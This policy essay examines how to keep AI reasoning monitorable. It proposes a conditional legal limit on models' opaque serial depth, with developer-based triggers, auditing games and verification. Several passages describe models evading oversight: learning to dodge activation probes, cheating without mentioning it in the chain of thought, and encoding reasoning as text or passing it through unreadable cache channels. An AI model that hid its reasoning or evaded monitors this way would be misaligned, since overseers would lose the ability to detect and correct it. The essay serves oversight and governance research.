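The industry already had a norm of sorts. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised preferring architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability catches up. The Forum's example is a company that turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. The Forum also said that other considerations may override its recommendations. Because all else is rarely equal, a developer that wanted a deeper architecture could nearly always find an overriding consideration. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues was weaker still, recommending only that developers "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability.

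The Forum chose not to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because public attention might push developers to train their models to write presentable reasoning. This is a good reason to give outside reviewers confidential access instead.

After the news about Astra, several researchers wanted firmer measures. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a large model that was recurrent or otherwise impossible to monitor would be "one of the darkest" of the present AI era, and he hoped companies would commit to preventing it. Jasmine Wang called for a commitment or standard across companies to avoid neuralese. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued for shared bounds on monitorability, which would be closer to an outcome rule.

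Korbak added that the dark day had not yet come, although Astra reportedly reuses its layers and is recurrent in that sense. The parties to a promise not to train "recurrent" models would therefore disagree about which models count. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point to Pachocki, writing that an industry standard would require careful technical specifications as well as political will. If the limit were stated as a depth, the parties could at least debate a specific number.

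No joint commitment of this kind seems to have become public by early December. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it didn't name the limit. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's methods, none of which limits architecture. OpenAI also has a standing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought, but that concerns training.

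Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI by then, objected to how people were settling the question. He compared the dispute to arguing online about companies' finances instead of relying on audited accounts. He wanted legislation under which independent experts would examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

The comparison with accounting is a good one, because auditors need a standard to check against, and that standard could include opaque serial depth. But an audit mostly establishes facts. An auditor could have confirmed Astra's depth in September, and researchers would still have disagreed about whether OpenAI should have built a model that deep.

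Pachocki also wants a decision rule. He proposes turning companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He doesn't say where the bar should be or whether a model's architecture would count towards meeting it. If the bar only requires enough confidence in monitoring, it is an outcome rule, and someone still has to measure monitorability.

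### Regulating the developer

Before the Astra dispute, Ball had proposed a different way to avoid writing technology into law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a statute should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

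Ball and Ramakrishnan were responding to laws that use a technical property to decide which models to cover. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced o1, which got much of its ability from reasoning at length before it answered. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet could outperform many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company spending to remain a useful trigger for longer than training compute, partly because companies change more slowly than models and partly because legislators can follow changes in companies more easily.

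A law aimed at developers can also cover risks that can't be seen in any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a powerful model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, which are riskier together than either is alone. A similar case for readable reasoning would be a team of agents that each write out their reasoning but send each other unreadable vectors.

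This approach settles who must comply but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open and accept that some could concern the properties of models. A developer-based law could therefore contain a neutral duty to manage risk or a strict cap on depth. Even their sample definition of AI research mentions "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", so it is hard to keep technology out of the text entirely.

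### A conditional limit on depth

These proposals contain most of the parts of a conditional rule, though nobody seems to have put one forward as a whole. The following version is a construction from them:

1. The rule applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. Before a large training run, the developer reports the planned model's opaque serial depth to an outside verifier.
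3. If the depth is above 34,000, the law presumes that the developer may not deploy the model, either publicly or for its own work.
4. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that overseers can monitor the model as well as a comparable model that reasons in text.
5. The regulator reviews the threshold and the tests every two years.

The threshold of 34,000 is twice the maximum for open models that reason in text, which is 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model exceeded it, so the limit should not affect current models. An ordinary transformer with a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would need almost 400 layers to reach the threshold.

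The presumption determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. An ordinary outcome rule requires the regulator to prove that a model is not monitorable, so weak tests favour the developer. The conditional rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who can't deploy the model if the tests are too weak to show that it is monitorable. This gives companies that want latent reasoning a strong reason to pay for better tests and interpretability. Hubinger's critic had suggested combining a promise about architecture with one about monitorability, partly to give interpretability research more time. The conditional rule also covers both, but it lifts the limit on architecture when the evidence of monitorability is good enough.

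How strict this rule is depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose monitors catch 95% of sabotage by this year's text-reasoning models, 85% next year and 70% the year after. If a deep model only has to match the latest of these, the standard falls every year without anyone deciding to lower it. A fixed standard of 95% would avoid this, but if it applied only to deep models, the regulator would refuse a deep model while allowing a shallow one that was just as hard to monitor. Holding both to the fixed standard would be fairer, and would make the rule a general outcome rule.

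The Forum's norm ends when interpretability catches up, and the rebuttal in the conditional rule has much the same effect for individual models. A review date is still useful because someone has to check whether the threshold is badly placed. The law also needs to specify what happens if the regulator misses that date. Since a developer can rebut the presumption at any time, letting the rule continue seems less risky than letting it lapse by accident.

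### Three models under the rule

The imaginary 100-layer transformer from earlier, with a depth of about 8,600, makes a convenient starting point. Its developer could change it in three ways:

| Change | Approximate depth | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Run every layer twice | 17,200 | No |
| Pass internal vectors forward for 1,000 steps | 8,600,000 | Yes |
| Double the width and keep the same 100 layers | 9,000 | No |

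A developer that doubled its model's depth would report the change and could deploy the model. That seems reasonable if depth is what matters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a looped model is not inherently harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth. A rule about depth would treat the two the same, unlike a rule against looping.

But the developer can easily increase the depth further. If it looped only the middle 50 layers, six runs would give a depth of about 30,100, still below the threshold of 34,000, and a seventh would take it to 34,400. The verifier therefore needs to know the largest number of loops at which the model works well, as well as the number planned for release. Redwood also suggests a new monitorability assessment whenever a new architecture significantly increases depth. Under the conditional rule, bad results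 from such an assessment would have no legal effect below the threshold, so the developer could give up a lot of readability before the presumption applied.

**Latent reasoning with strong interpretability.** This model is about 250 times over the limit, so the developer has to rebut the presumption, and it might have good tools for doing so. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before people respond. So companies already use probes, although the later layers probably get much of their information from text.

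The developer could show that its monitors catch known kinds of sabotage, but it would be much harder to show that overseers would notice something unexpected. Redwood proposes auditing games for this, in which auditors work out what a model does wrong, what motives explain it, what triggers it and which part of training caused it.

Suppose researchers plant 20 flaws each in a text-reasoning model and the latent one, and auditors find 14 in the first and 13 in the second. With so few flaws, the true success rate on the latent model could still be more than 30 percentage points lower. To rule out a gap of more than 10 points, researchers would need about 160 flaws in each model, even if the auditors did equally well on both. Redwood expects these auditing games to take significantly more work than its other tests. For now, a strict standard of proof would therefore work much like a ban, and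 a loose one could let through a model that people understand far less well.

The developer would also have to keep its tools out of training. If it penalised the model whenever a probe detected something suspicious, the model might learn to evade the probe, as OpenAI's agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

Doubling a model's width while keeping the same architecture adds less than 5% to its depth, and better training data adds nothing. But OpenAI's November study found that better pretraining raises no-CoT capability, which a depth threshold does not measure.

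Redwood suggests another measure that could help. A company would score each model on a general capability index, with and without written reasoning, and compare how much the two scores rose from earlier models. Suppose that in the past, a 10-point gain with written reasoning came with a 6-point gain without it. A new model that gained 10 points with written reasoning and 12 without it would stand out. However, the measure is poor at detecting steady growth. A larger model that followed the old trend, gaining 10 and 6, would not stand out even though it could do more without written reasoning than any earlier model.

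An absolute limit on no-CoT capability would catch the steady ones too. It would also restrict almost every way of improving a model, and a participant in the discussion of Hubinger's similar proposal called it "somewhat of a capability cap". The developer's best way to make a rebuttal might be the kind of extra training that Anwar and colleagues tested, which made models' written reasoning more informative without changing their architecture.

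Using test results as a trigger has another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. A company that feared a no-CoT limit might not try very hard to find out what its model could do without writing out its reasoning. A trigger based on depth doesn't create this incentive, because a verifier can calculate depth from the model's design.

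### Ways around the measure

Sheffield and colleagues anticipated several ways a developer could try to make a deep model look shallow. A model might convert its internal numbers into ordinary words and back again, so that it appeared to reason in text but was using the words as a code. Their definition doesn't count such words as readable. It also excludes a blend of several words that the model feeds back to itself. Developers can also lower their official figure by finding a shallower circuit for the same computation, so Redwood wants any such method applied to the open models used for comparison too.

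Copying is harder to deal with. A company could build a very deep model for research and train a shallow one to imitate it. The shallow model would pass the depth test, but Sheffield and colleagues think it could inherit some of the deep model's dangers. They suggest that companies disclose this kind of training. The conditional rule would need to treat using a model to train another as a kind of deployment. Otherwise, the deep model could influence everything the company released without triggering the presumption.

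Depth also fails to capture most of the information agents can pass to each other by sharing caches, which is why Redwood wants companies to disclose such channels separately. A legislature could turn this disclosure into a second trigger, with a presumption against unreadable channels between agents. The presumption would need an exception for harmless sharing, since reusing a cache saves computation. The exception could cover any cache that the receiving agent could have calculated itself from text that overseers can read, because such a cache carries no extra message.

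The measure can also be unfair to a developer that isn't trying to evade it. A company with a design like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, whose high depth comes from a flaw in the definition, might have to spend months rebutting a presumption that should not have applied. The two-year review would be too slow for such cases, so the regulator would need the power to correct the calculation sooner.

### Who would check?

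Sheffield and colleagues think that existing consumer AI models, given their paper and the details of an architecture, can calculate reasonable bounds on the architecture's depth. It is harder to know whether a company has described the architecture it actually uses.

Companies guard this information closely, and they have some good reasons. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up, so any particular disclosure should require an extraordinary public interest. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law describing dangerous algorithms could reveal secrets to foreign adversaries. Rivals could learn from even a single number, such as a company's reported depth. If it suddenly doubled, they could guess that the company had started looping and that looping worked.

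Redwood suggests that verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and that employees could report false statements to them directly. The public would get a rough distribution of depths, redacted where necessary. This is cheap and could start soon, and a false figure would be risky for a company if many of its engineers knew the true one. But the approach depends on how many people know the true figure and whether they trust the verifier to protect them. For a binding rule with large sums at stake, verifiers would probably also need to inspect code and confirm that the same code runs on the company's machines.

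Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. The international case is the hardest, since a government is unlikely to let a foreign verifier question engineers at its leading laboratories. They recommend that governments set up verification infrastructure now, before deciding whether they want a rule, because it would be useful whatever the size of the monitorability tax. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to preserve the present architecture fail.
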